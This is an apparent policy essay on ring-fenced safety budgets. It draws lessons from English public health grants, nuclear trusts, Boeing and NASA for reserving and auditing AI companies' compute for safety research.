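Suppose a company spends 100 on safety, none of it protected. It announces a ring-fenced safety fund of 30 and quietly withdraws 30 from its other safety work. It now spends 30 from the fund and 70 on other safety work, so the total is still 100. Economists call this problem fungibility, meaning that protected money easily takes the place of unprotected money.

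The fund protects the safety teams from the largest cuts but doesn't increase their total budget. Managers could previously have taken all 100 for a late model and can now take only 70. They can still take those 70 without breaking the rule, so the ring-fence has no effect unless total safety spending would otherwise fall below 30.

One remedy is to forbid the organisation from using the fund to replace its own spending. The main American federal grant for schools with many poor pupils has such a rule. This is hard to enforce because someone has to work out what the school district would have spent without the grant. A company could more easily promise that its total safety spending will never fall below the previous year's. Anyone with access to the accounts could check this, but the promise would require very little of a company that triples in size every year.

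### Rail and nuclear funds

Britain's rail regulator, now called the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), decides how much Network Rail, which runs the tracks, can spend over each five-year period. For 2014 to 2019, it set up a ring-fenced fund for safety at level crossings, where roads and footpaths cross the railway. It also told Network Rail to deliver its whole programme for £1.7 billion less than the company had wanted, according to Rail Technology Magazine's *ORR offers rail savings compromise at £1.7bn for CP5 2014-19* (2013). A ring-fence is most useful when money is tight like this, because managers have to find savings elsewhere. But the number of crossings that Network Rail closed or improved would be a poor measure of the fund's effect, because the company also had a legal duty to keep crossings safe and might have done some of the work anyway.

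The regulator still decides what Network Rail should spend in certain areas, and in a later settlement ORR required it to set aside £1.5 billion. But ORR doesn't favour ring-fencing everywhere. ORR (2026) reviewed the funds that Network Rail builds up from risk fees paid by other organisations. It found little financial justification for ring-fencing them and thought the administrative costs would be too burdensome. The fees were already higher than the funds needed to break even. Ring-fencing mostly adds administrative work when a fund has plenty of money and nobody is trying to take it.

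The money for dismantling American nuclear plants has stronger protection. A closed reactor earns nothing, so its owner could run out of money before dismantling it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore requires owners to show that they will have the money, and most do so by paying into a trust fund that is separate from the company's assets and outside its control. Owners can withdraw the money only in stages. They may first use 3% of a standard amount for planning. They may use another 20% after they have shut the reactor permanently and submitted a plan, and they need a detailed cost estimate for the site before they can spend the rest.

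A manager facing a budget shortfall this year can't borrow from such a trust, but the money still isn't completely secure. The trust's investments can lose value, and the regulator can relax the rules. In 2015 the Commission let Entergy, which owned the closed Vermont Yankee plant, use the plant's fund to manage spent fuel, which the rules didn't count as decommissioning. The state of Vermont objected.

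Decommissioning is also easier to fund than AI safety. It is one large job at a fairly predictable time, so a trust can hold the money for decades. Safety researchers need resources every week. A trust could pay for outside testers or rented cloud computing, but it couldn't easily hold a share of the chips in a company's own data centres.

### Boeing's $455 million

In January 2021 prosecutors agreed to postpone a charge that Boeing had conspired to deceive the American aviation regulator about the 737 MAX, and to drop it eventually if the company kept certain promises. In May 2024 they found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty and to spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety. A judge rejected that plea deal in December 2024, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution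 Agreement* (2025), which Boeing signed on 29 May, kept the spending requirement.

Boeing's spending counts toward the $455 million if it falls between 24 July 2024, ten months before the signing, and the end of the agreement. Boeing can include the cost of carrying out an outside compliance consultant's recommendations, but not the consultant's fees. It must send prosecutors proof of its spending at least twice a year. The agreement lasts until at least the end of May 2027, unless prosecutors release Boeing sooner. If Boeing breaks the agreement, they can extend it by up to a year, and they can also bring charges.

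Boeing may be able to meet the $455 million requirement with money it already planned to spend. When prosecutors first proposed the sum in 2024, the U.S. Department of Justice described it as an average yearly increase of about 75% over what Boeing had planned to spend on its corporate compliance programme that year. But the $455 million is a total, not an addition to existing plans, and spending on quality and safety also counts towards it. If Boeing had already planned to spend, say, $90 million a year on compliance and $100 million a year on quality and safety, it would spend $570 million over three years and meet the requirement without any new spending. Its real quality budget is presumably much larger than $100 million a year. Boeing sends proof of its spending to prosecutors and not to the public, so outsiders can't tell how much of it is new.

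Relatives of some crash victims opposed the agreement, arguing among other things that the legal time limit for the charge had passed, which would make the threat of prosecution empty. The judge didn't settle that point. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), he agreed with them that the agreement did not secure the accountability needed for public safety, and he objected that Boeing could choose its own consultant instead of answering to an independent monitor. He dismissed the charge anyway, because he had no authority to substitute his judgement for the prosecutors'.

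After the ruling, Boeing said it would honour the agreement, Fortune (2025) reports. An appeals court turned down the families' petitions in March 2026 and refused to rehear the case in May, and its decision took effect on 18 June, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. The agreement therefore stands, but it is too early to judge what the spending has achieved.

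### England's public health grant

England has a long public record of a ring-fence under financial pressure. In April 2013 the government moved many public health services, such as sexual health clinics and help for smokers, from the National Health Service to 152 local councils. It gave them £2.7 billion for the first year and ring-fenced the money to protect these services. The National Audit Office's *Public Health England's grant to local authorities* (2014) reports that the government raised the grant by 5.5% in the first year and 5% in the second. Meanwhile, its other funding for councils was falling, by 28% in real terms over the spending period that began in 2010.

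Within a year the BMJ, a medical journal, reported that councils were diverting money from their public health grants. *Raiding the public health budget* (Iacobucci, 2014) used freedom of information requests to ask every council which services it had started and stopped paying for. Of the 143 that answered, 45 had stopped at least one service. Some councils were combining several contracts into one or dropping services that hadn't worked, so stopping a service didn't always mean that money had been diverted. But many councils were using the grant to support services that had lost other funding, including parks, housing and advice bureaux.

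Sheffield replied that it had cut the value of most contracts paid for by its public health grant by 11%. This freed about £3 million for work the council had previously funded itself, such as breastfeeding support and help for victims of domestic abuse. The grant was about £30 million, so roughly a tenth of it replaced the council's own money. Sheffield explained that these services would otherwise have been vulnerable to cuts.

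Councils and officials defended the practice. Whitehouse Consulting's *Councils using public health budgets to fund other services says BMJ* (2014) reports that the Local Government Association, which represents councils, called the BMJ's report "scaremongering" and said public health spending had stayed consistent. Duncan Selbie, who ran the national agency that paid the grant, told Iacobucci that the duty was "to improve the public's health, not to provide a public health service". If a domestic abuse service prevents more illness than the contract it displaces, the switch is a good use of the money.

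The Association and the BMJ could both have been right. A council that spends its entire grant on public health will report steady spending even if it has withdrawn its own money. Jeremy Wight, a former director of public health in Sheffield, wrote in a later letter to the journal that the grant was ring-fenced but councils' wider public health budgets were not (Wight (2016), in *Huge potential from putting public health into local government is being lost*).

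The National Audit Office concluded in December 2014 that councils could use the grant for services they had previously funded in other ways, as long as they met their responsibilities, and that this might reduce total spending on public health. It also found mistakes in the councils' provisional returns for the first year, in which 81 of the 152 councils reported spending nothing on at least one of the six services the government required them to provide.

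A month later Margaret Hodge, the chair of Parliament's spending watchdog, repeatedly asked officials how much of the grant had replaced councils' own spending. The Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2015) records that none of them had a figure. Selbie said that his agency had looked for irregular spending and found none, and that the auditors had agreed. But the rules allowed councils to replace their own money with the grant, so an auditor checking whether they had followed the rules would have found nothing wrong.

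Auditors found that Northamptonshire County Council broke the rules by spending £8 million of the grant on other services between 2015 and 2018, according to the BBC's *Northamptonshire County Council misappropriate £8m of public health money*. The council had earlier rejected a recommendation for an independent check on its use of the grant, and at one point the national agency was questioning up to £16 million, the BBC (2018) reported. In June 2018 the council and the agency agreed that the council would put £8 million back into local public health. A spokesperson said the money would have to come "from other places" but didn't yet know which, according to Public Finance's *Northants agrees to spend £8m on public health after grant row* (2018). The ring-fence got the money returned, but some of it came back years after the council should have spent it.

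The ring-fence controlled how councils used the grant but didn't protect its size, and the largest losses came from the government itself. In 2015 the government took £200 million out of the grant partway through the year, despite the ring-fence. The Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, criticised the cut at the time. The Treasury pointed to money that councils had not spent, but the Local Government Association replied in *Public Health Funding* that most of this was deliberate saving for later years, which the ring-fence was supposed to encourage. The association's *Public Health Grant allocations to local authorities 2025/26* reports that the grant lost £858 million in real terms between 2015 and 2024. Byworth (2026), in *How to deliver on the shift from sickness to prevention*, points out that it will remain below its 2015–16 level, after inflation, for the next three years.

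### The case for a ring-fence

Supporters of ring-fencing can answer that it at least made cuts to public health spending in England visible. Before 2013 the health department didn't routinely collect full figures on this spending, so local managers could cut it without anyone adding up the cuts. The separate grant gave campaigners a figure to defend. It also gave Northamptonshire's auditors a rule to apply to the missing £8 million, which would otherwise have counted as an ordinary budget decision.

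A ring-fence also forces someone to explicitly decide to move safety staff. Without one, a research chief can move ten engineers from safety to a late model with a short message, promise to return them soon and then forget. A ring-fence requires the chief to ask, give a reason and accept a date for their return. Some requests would never be made, because they would look bad in writing. Others would succeed, as the Treasury's did, but the safety team would know how much it had lost and who had decided. OpenAI's Superalignment researchers had no such record, and apparently never learned what their promised 20% meant.

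This benefit depends on people reading the record. If a company hides its transfer decisions even from its own safety staff, a manager may find signing a request almost as easy as sending a short message.

### The case against

Critics expect managers to relabel other work as safety. England's grant conditions leave plenty of room for such relabelling. A council may put grant money into a fund that also pays for its other functions, if it believes they have "a significant effect on public health" and the arrangement is good value. A council could make that case for parks, housing and much else. An AI company could just as plausibly charge its safety budget for training it would do anyway to sell the product.

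The English government has responded by reserving parts of the ring-fenced budget for narrower purposes. Councils can't spend the money reserved for smokers on enforcing tobacco laws or discouraging teenagers from vaping, even though both might reduce smoking. Narrow rules like these make relabelling harder, but they also exclude useful work that the people who wrote them didn't think of or found too hard to define.

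A guaranteed minimum can also become a maximum, because a finance director who has given safety its promised 10% can easily refuse requests for more. The Faculty of Public Health, a professional body, noted that English councils budgeted £2.84 billion for public health in 2014–15, about £54 million (2%) more than their ring-fenced grant. That is roughly what one would expect if councils treated the grant as a ceiling. But they were also short of money, and the figure leaves out spending on housing and other things that affect health, so it is weak evidence that the ring-fence held spending down.

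Protected money can go to waste when needs change. If managers lose whatever they haven't spent by the end of the year, they will spend it whether or not they need to. Letting them carry it over should solve this, but the Treasury's cut in 2015 showed councils that reserves can become a target for cuts. Councillors in Leicestershire heard a similar warning about the 2026–27 budget, that if the county didn't spend its ring-fenced money, the government might reclaim it or reduce future grants, as had happened elsewhere with funding to help smokers quit (Leicestershire County Council). In an AI company the waste would be idle chips, which would be hard to justify to colleagues whose model is late. A safety team could lend out its idle chips by the day, with the right to take them back the next morning.

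The objection I would expect engineers to raise is that a separate budget separates safety from engineering.

Boeing's history gives this some support. During its first agreement with prosecutors, the company made its compliance programme more independent and capable. Yet the U.S. Department of Justice found that senior executives still prioritised moving aircraft through the factories over reducing out-of-sequence work, in which staff complete a missed assembly step later and are more likely to introduce defects. Boeing's assessments from 2021 to 2023 had identified this work as a risk, but the compliance office took no part in them, so its improvements did little good on the production line.

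An AI company could have the same problem, because much alignment work takes place during post-training. Safety staff with their own budget and managers might write careful reports that the engineers never read. A ring-fenced budget can instead pay for safety specialists who work inside the engineering teams. But when a model runs late, those specialists are the easiest to move to other work, and their timesheets are the hardest to check.

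### Matching the design to the failure

Most of these failures have a partial remedy, and most of the remedies have a cost.

| Failure | Design feature that helps | Cost or remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth makes a fixed amount trivial | A percentage of current resources, with a fixed minimum | May exceed what safety teams can use |
| The company redefines the total | A broad denominator, such as all compute | Includes activity unrelated to research |
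| Managers cut safety just before a launch | A weekly minimum and reserved testing days | Less flexibility in a real emergency |
| Protected money replaces other safety money | A minimum for total safety spending | Needs reliable figures for earlier years |
| Managers relabel other work as safety | A narrow list of permitted uses, checked by an auditor | Excludes some useful work |
| Teams waste money or leave chips idle | Carry-over, and short loans of chips | Reserves attract cuts, and loans may become permanent |
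| Safety staff lose touch with engineers | Protected posts inside engineering teams | Their time is harder to check |

For a company worried mainly about late models, the weekly minimum and the reserved testing days matter most. A three-week delay creates pressure for only a few weeks, so the company could cut safety work during that time and still meet an annual percentage. The minimum for total spending comes next, because without it managers can take any money that isn't ring-fenced.

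None of these features binds the people who can rewrite the rule, as England's councils learned in 2015. A company can make rewriting it less tempting by delaying when changes take effect. If any cut to the ring-fenced budget takes 90 days to come into force, a manager whose model is three weeks late gains nothing by asking for one.

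## How much computing power should be reserved for safety, and could outsiders check it?

Researchers have proposed reserving anything from 5% to a third of an AI company's resources for safety. Nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety compute lowers the risk of a disaster, so these figures are based on judgement, analogy or models with assumed inputs. An auditor with good access could probably check how many chip-hours a company used and roughly what for, but deciding which of that work made its models safer is much harder.

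### Where the numbers come from

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other AI researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). They wanted safety funding to be comparable to capability funding, so the figure reflects their priorities more than an estimate of what the research would cost. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of July 2026. Reserving a third of that compute for safety would increase safety's share more than fivefold.

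The most drastic figures come from *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group wants the American government to be able to slow capability research. It suggests requiring companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, which would leave at most 5% for capability research. These percentages are only examples, and the group spent about a week on its proposals. The safety minimum would start at around 5%, low enough that little harm would follow if companies effectively used all of it for capabilities. It would rise once the rules seemed to produce safety progress without much capability progress.

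These fractions apply to different totals. If a company uses 45 of its 100 units of compute to serve customers and 55 for research, a third of its research compute is about 18 units, whereas a quarter of all its compute is 25. Under the AI Futures Project's full minimums, safety research would get at least five times as much compute as capability research. In Anthropic's July week, by the company's own cautious count, capability research got nearly sixteen times as much compute as safety research.

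### A comparison with nuclear plants

In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, ptd (2026) bases the 25% figure on nuclear power. According to ptd, safety often accounts for 20 to 30% of a nuclear plant's capital costs, and 25% is the midpoint. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score.

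ptd gets 205 by comparing two disasters. It puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion, and the damage from the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, arguably the worst AI attack so far, at $3 to 6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack scored 169. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points. Starting from $4.5 billion, the middle of the range, damage would have to double about 7.3 times to match Chernobyl. That adds about 36 points to 169, which gives 205.

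ptd admits that the doubling rule is heavily simplified. It is also decisive, because if danger doubled every 3 points the same sum would give 191, and if it doubled every 10 points it would give 242. The rule borrows from a rough relation between the index and the length of tasks that models can complete, and a model that can work for twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous.

The nuclear percentage has other problems. Regulators tell the builders of a reactor what it must withstand, engineers design it accordingly, and the share of the cost that goes to safety follows from the design. A simpler reactor that cools itself without pumps could be safer even if a smaller share of its cost went to safety. Builders also know fairly well what a containment building or a backup pump will do, while much AI safety spending pays for research that may fail.

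The nuclear comparison is weakest on timing. A nuclear plant has its safety systems before it first runs, but ptd's commitment would start only when AI could do about as much damage as the worst nuclear accident. That is just 5 points below the level at which AI outperforms top human experts at almost everything in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. ptd concedes that 25% is too little at that stage, but argues that companies might accept it and that it could set a precedent for stricter rules. The comparison shows that an industry can spend a quarter of its construction costs on safety and still build plants, but not that a quarter is the right amount for AI.

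### Who gives up the compute?

Compute reserved for safety has to come from somewhere. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the choice for a single company under a regulator. The company divides its compute among capability research (*x*), safety research (*s*) and customers (*i*), so that

*x* + *s* + *i* = 1

The model covers a "takeoff period", from when AI automates coding to when it outperforms top experts. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, with 50% of compute going to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. The company's total compute doubles every six months.

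The speed of capability research is proportional to the square root of the compute it receives, so halving its share slows progress at any given moment to about 71% of what it would otherwise be. The company's growing stock of chips partly offsets this slowdown, so the whole period lasts only 4.1 months longer.

Safety research builds knowledge that reduces all later risk. In Gan's baseline, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because staff learn from studying models already in use, for example. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share. The speed of learning, relative to its speed at a 5% share, is therefore

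*y* = ½ + ½ × √(*s* / 0.05)

Doubling the share to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth, and quadrupling it speeds up learning by half.

The risk is that people permanently lose control of AI. Some of it builds up with every month that a dangerous model exists, and some comes with each gain in capability, however slowly the company makes that gain. Gan adds all of this up, after allowing for safety knowledge, into a total *H*. The probability of a catastrophe during the period is

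*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*)

The regulator wants to make *P* as small as possible within two limits. In the main case, customers can lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise have received during the period, and no capability milestone can be delayed by more than 12 months.

The regulator could move one more percentage point of compute into safety by taking it from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service immediately but doesn't delay new capabilities. Taking it from capability research slows progress by about 0.11 months per point, which gives safety researchers more time before each new capability but also keeps the company at each dangerous level for longer. In the baseline, a point taken from capability research reduces risk by 25% more than a point taken from customers.

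Slowing capability research also hurts customers, and how much depends on what they gain when the frontier is finished and that research no longer needs its chips. If customers can use all of those chips immediately, their share rises from 45% to 95%. They then lose a lot from any delay, so taking the safety compute from customers in the first place does less harm. If the freed chips don't suit customer work, customers stay at 45% and lose little by waiting, so taking the compute from capability research does less harm. The two options break even when customers' share after completion is 63.5%.

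A manager whose model is late would probably prefer to take the compute for safety from customers, because that leaves the launch date unchanged. But Gan's reading of Anthropic's accounts favours taking it from capability research. In Gan's model, the compute should come from research whenever research uses more than 64% of the total, whatever happens to the freed chips. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on things other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and the company's internal use of its models, however, so research's true share could be below 64%.

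### What the model predicts, and why it isn't a forecast

In the main case, if safety's share of compute is constant, customers can pay for raising it from 5% to just under 15%, which lowers the modelled probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. The probability falls to 51% if the company instead gives safety more than a third of its compute at the start and reduces that to 5% by halfway to the final capability level. A high early share works better because knowledge gained early protects everything that follows, and because early compute is less valuable to customers, since models are weaker and there are fewer chips.

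Gan also runs the model with a starting risk of 25%, which falls to 14%. In both cases the plan cuts the total *H* roughly in half. Gan is therefore applying one claim, that this much extra safety work halves the danger, to two guesses about how large the danger is.

Both guesses are inputs to the calculation. The 75% comes from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project, which also suggested that a careful regulatory regime might lower the risk to about 40%. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk by the same amount. At that productivity, each month of devoting 5% of compute to safety lowers all later risk by about 8%. No experiment has established such a rate, and if the true rate were much lower, the same compute would reduce risk much less.

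The model also includes only one company. It represents rivals as a fixed deadline, so they never respond to what the company does. Its comparisons between ways of reserving compute are therefore more useful than its risk percentages.

### Fixing a share in advance

A company or government that promises a share today doesn't know how productive safety research will be. To test how much this matters, Gan has the regulator choose one constant rule before learning which of 13 versions of the technology is real. The versions differ, for instance, in how fast safety research progresses and whether its results still hold for stronger models.

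In the ten versions where safety work doesn't advance capability, the regulator loses very little by lacking full information. In the main case, the fixed rule comes within 0.15 percentage points of the constant rule the regulator would have chosen with full information. This is partly because the regulator knows in advance how much customers will lose from each share. Poor safety research makes a given share less effective but doesn't increase that loss.

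The exception is when safety work also advances capability. The frontier then arrives sooner and customers lose less, so the regulator could have reserved more compute for safety than it did. Risk can be 5.9 points higher than necessary if customers can use all the freed chips, and more under other assumptions. The regulator would avoid this excess risk if it knew in advance whether safety work advances capability, but knowing whether safety research is weak would not reduce it.

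In this model, keeping the share constant is a larger mistake than not knowing the technology. A constant share leaves the risk nearly 7 points higher than the plan that starts high and tapers off. This counts against promising most of the compute late, as OpenAI's Superalignment pledge did on one reading, with most of it due in the fourth year. It also counts against ptd's trigger, which would bring in the 25% just before Gan's period ends. The AI Futures Project's plan fits better, even though its share rises, because the 5% minimum would be an earlier pilot and the group models the full 25% as starting when AI automates coding, which is where Gan's period begins.

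### Counting the chips

A promise to reserve a share of computing power for safety is worth little if nobody outside the company can check it. Dean and Larsen describe how a company could produce figures that an auditor could test, though their main aim is to verify limits on capability research.

The company would first log every job on its chips. Each entry would record the chip-hours, the type of chip, who started the job and when. Depending on the job, the entry would also record the code and data, the model involved, and whether the output is used to train another model. If an AI agent started the job, the entry would identify that agent.

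The company would then convert different chips to a common unit, such as the equivalent of an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Without this step, it could keep its promise while giving safety teams older, slower chips. If safety gets 10% of all chip-hours, but on chips that do only 40% as much work per hour as the rest, its real share of computing power is about 4%.

AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and estimate how many chips were idle. Dean and Larsen give a hypothetical example of the published result and show how it might change if the company accepted a limit on capability work.

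| Use of compute | No limit | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters and monitors against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capability | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The small remainder is customer activity that the company later uses for training. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing these totals every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects other than capability research. An independent auditor would verify the report. Reporting this often would also show whether a company had borrowed chips from safety work just before a launch, which an annual average can hide.

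### Errors and loopholes

Dean and Larsen don't think this basic procedure could withstand a company determined to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even then.

How reassuring that is depends on what the 6% refers to. If it means 6% of each figure, a reported 4% would be accurate to within a quarter of a percentage point. If it means six percentage points of all compute, a company that reports 19% for capability research might really be using 25%. That error may be tolerable when checking a limit that requires a large cut in capability research, but too large to protect a small safety budget. The unrestricted company in the table gives only 4% of its compute to research with little effect on capability, so an auditor couldn't be sure that any of that research took place.

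Dean and Larsen identify seven kinds of attack on their scheme, five against the logging and two against the later sorting and reporting. They worry particularly about external compute and misclassified capability work, because a company can end up doing either without anyone deciding to lie. With external compute, another firm might generate training data on its own chips and sell it to the company, so the work never appears in the log. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy such data. Dean and Larsen also mention executives who deceive the auditor and conspiracies unknown to the company's leaders.

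Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that an auditor has to check that a company's visible chips do what it claims and that it has no hidden ones. Purchase records, electricity use and cloud contracts should make it hard to hide a large data centre. Engineers have proposed chips and external devices that would confirm how a company uses its hardware without revealing its secrets. The AI Futures Project thinks that government-backed auditors with extensive access would be enough within one country, but that rival countries would need stronger technical checks.

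Some researchers would prefer to limit which models a company may use for AI research, for instance by requiring models that are at least several months old. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) tentatively concludes that limits on compute are about as good or slightly better, and that combining the two would be ideal. A rule about old models still requires the auditor to account for all the company's chips, since the company could run a newer model on hidden ones.

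Companies don't yet keep the accounts outsiders would need to check how much computing power goes to safety. Anthropic's prospectus describes its compute as a single pool that the company assesses "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and its 6% figure relied on staff labelling one week's work as best they could, Gan notes. OpenAI has moved some way towards outside scrutiny. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with four independent assessors, who can receive source code, training data and unfinished models where an evaluation needs them, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. But their first assignments concern whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards work, so measuring computing power would be a separate job.

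### Capability work that passes as safety work

Suppose a company uses 60% of its compute for capability research and 5% for safety. Without changing what its data centres run, it can raise the safety share to 25% by relabelling a third of its capability research, perhaps the training that teaches models to follow instructions.

An honest company can make a similar mistake. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and his colleagues used general tests to give each of dozens of language models a capability score, then checked how closely the models' results on safety tests followed it. On many safety tests, including some that measure truthfulness, models did better simply because they were more capable. A developer could train a bigger model and call its better results safety progress. Not all the safety tests followed this pattern. For example, more capable models did worse on a test that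 counts knowledge useful for building a weapon as a danger, because they had more of that knowledge.

A safety result that tracks capability can still be useful, since a model that makes fewer false statements is better for its users whatever the cause. But a reserved budget should go to work that wouldn't otherwise happen, and a company doesn't need a reserved budget to make its models more capable. Auditors could adapt the method of Ren and his colleagues by picking projects that the company labels as safety and asking whether a larger model would have brought the same improvement.

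More recent proposals use accounting rules to deal with the ambiguity. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capability, however slightly, as capability work, even if it also makes models safer. This rule is hard to exploit, but it penalises research that serves both purposes. A company with a strict safety quota might therefore move its alignment researchers from post-training to separate projects that look more clearly like safety work but are less important.

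The AI Futures Project would have auditors check that a company publishes the code and results from its reserved compute, with limited exceptions, so they would mostly not have to judge what counts as safety. A company that used those chips for capability research would bear the entire cost and share the benefit with all its competitors. But a company won't want to run safety experiments on its newest model if it then has to publish how the model works, and experiments on older models may miss the problems that matter. The group would let auditors approve some secrecy case by case. It also considers a quota for private research a competitive alternative, though auditors would then have to judge whether the work is safety research and estimate how much its findings would help the company's frontier models.

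Publication looks like the better starting point for long-term research, because competitors have a reason to read the results and complain if capability work is presented as safety research. It is a poor fit for security and misuse testing, where a published weakness also helps attackers, so that work probably needs a confidential audit.

### When chips aren't what is missing

All of these schemes measure a resource that goes into safety work. For OpenAI's Superalignment team, which repeatedly asked for chips and didn't get them, more compute would probably have meant more research. Other safety teams may be shorter of people, ideas or time than of compute.

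Raising safety's share of compute from 5% to 25% speeds up learning by about 62%, according to Gan's formula. The speedup falls to 31% if three-quarters of learning needs no dedicated compute, and to 12% if nine-tenths needs none. Nobody knows which figure is closest to the truth, but in every case five times the compute produces much less than five times the progress.

A sudden increase in safety compute could also be wasted. Suppose a company's safety researchers can design and interpret experiments that use 8% of its compute. If a new rule gives them 25%, the remaining 17% will sit idle or go to poorly planned experiments. Hiring new researchers takes months, and the quickest way to get experienced ones is to move them from capability research, but a compute quota doesn't require companies to do that. This is a good reason to raise a minimum in stages and to let companies donate unused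 compute to outside safety groups, as the AI Futures Project would.

The shortage of safety researchers may ease as AI systems take over more of the research. Computing power would then partly replace staff, so the share of compute reserved for safety would measure effort better than it does today. Someone would still have to check the results, and unreliable AI systems could produce plausible but wrong safety findings faster than people could review them.

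Some safety measures are also valuable for only a few tasks. The Effective Altruism Forum post *can the safety tax be highly concentrated* argues that companies might get most of the available benefit by using expensive, specialised agents only for tasks that could lead to a catastrophe, which make up less than 1% of the total. If such an agent cost ten times as much to run and handled 1% of the work, total costs would rise by 9%, compared with 900% if it handled everything. A company that picked those tasks well could be safer than one that spent a larger share of its compute on safety indiscriminately, but it is difficult to recognise the dangerous tasks beforehand.

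Compute also can't replace calendar time. Giving safety testers a larger share of OpenAI's chips would not have moved the launch date that left them little time to test GPT-4o. A company's fortnightly compute report would reveal this kind of cut only if it also gave the number of days testers had with the final model and how many were originally planned.

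## Who should control the safety budget?

A reserve of chips or staff for safety work is weak protection if the executive responsible for the release can reassign it. That executive wants the reserve most when a model is late, and can take it without asking anyone. OpenAI came close to this arrangement in 2024, when Mira Murati refused to give the GPT-4o testers more time and also took part in decisions about the Superalignment team's chips.

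Control of a budget includes the powers to set the amount, spend it, move it during the year, and appoint and dismiss the person who spends it. A company can give these powers to different people, but a safety head's veto over transfers is weak if she can be dismissed for using it.

### Three places to keep the money

Suppose a safety team has 1,000 chips and the company's next model is three weeks late. The head of product wants to use 600 of those chips until the launch.

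If the head of product holds the safety budget, she can simply take from it when a model runs late. There are decent arguments for giving her control of it anyway. She knows both kinds of work, she can put safety specialists where the engineers will listen to them, and she will have to answer for a product that fails. Murati's earlier delays show that an executive in this position can protect safety. But that protection depends on her judgement when she is under the most pressure.

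If a separate safety head holds the budget and reports to the chief executive, the head of product has to ask for money from it. The safety head can refuse, and the chief executive then hears both sides and decides. This is an improvement, but the chief executive has often promised the release date to investors or the public. The arrangement protects safety only if the chief executive cares less about that date than the head of product does.

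It also relies on the safety head staying. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported in August 2026 that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, had recently left, as had Joshua Achiam, a former head of mission alignment, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left after less than a year. Axios gives no reasons for the departures, so they aren't evidence that anyone was overruled about resources. But a new safety head usually has less standing to refuse a powerful colleague, and the Superalignment team had already suffered from losing a senior defender.

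In the third arrangement, a committee that reports to the board holds the budget, and managers need its consent to move the chips. Its members have usually not promised anybody a launch date, but they meet rarely. If the committee meets every 13 weeks and a three-week loan of chips starts at a random time, the chance that a meeting falls during the loan is 3 in 13, or 23%. A committee that only receives reports will therefore usually hear about the loan after the launch. To prevent this, the committee has to consent before the chips are moved, and someone has to be available to decide within a day or two. For example, the committee could let the safety head lend up to 100 chips for a week on her own authority and require a call to its chair for anything larger.

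### NASA's safety offices before Columbia

For most of NASA's history, its safety staff got their funding from the programmes they oversaw. In the early 1960s the human spaceflight programme funded a reliability and quality office, but it had disappeared from the organisation charts by 1963. After a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test in 1967, Congress made NASA create separate safety offices, but their funding remained tied to the programmes, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board.

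The commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986 wanted a safety office that reported to NASA's administrator and was independent of the programmes. NASA created a headquarters office within months, but its head had no direct authority over safety work across the agency, and the programmes and field centres still funded that work. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, pointed out that the field centres' safety offices got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to check. It recommended central funding, which most NASA safety managers apparently wanted too. NASA had still not introduced it when the shuttle Columbia was lost 13 years later.

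The Columbia Accident Investigation Board proposed two changes at NASA in its *Recommendations*. The headquarters safety office would get its own resources and direct command of all the shuttle programme's safety staff. A new independent technical authority would set the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body that could waive them. Headquarters would fund this authority directly, and it would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost".

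The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and check for itself whether a shuttle was ready to launch. Under this proposal, the programme's managers could not have downgraded the October 2002 foam strike on their own. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a board member, according to the aviation journalist Warwick.

With separate funding for the authority, programme managers couldn't have cut its budget to save money, and the authority's engineers would have gained nothing by helping the programme to hurry.

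### What NASA built

In 2003 NASA created the NASA Engineering and Safety Center at its Langley field centre in Virginia to examine any of the agency's programmes (NASA). The board had not asked for the centre, but NASA moved faster on it than on any other part of its response. By the following spring the centre was carrying out independent tests, analyses and reviews with specialists from across the country, according to NASA's (2004) implementation plan. NASA funds it centrally, so a programme manager can't cut its budget, but it only gives advice and can't stop a launch.

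Before shuttle flights resumed in July 2005, NASA also set up the Independent Technical Authority. The agency's chief engineer gave warrants to specialists, who controlled the standards and waivers in their fields. Michael Griffin, who became administrator in 2005, soon replaced the warrants with a system that runs mostly through the engineering and safety organisations of the field centres. This brought the authority closer to the people with the technical knowledge, and also closer to the programmes.

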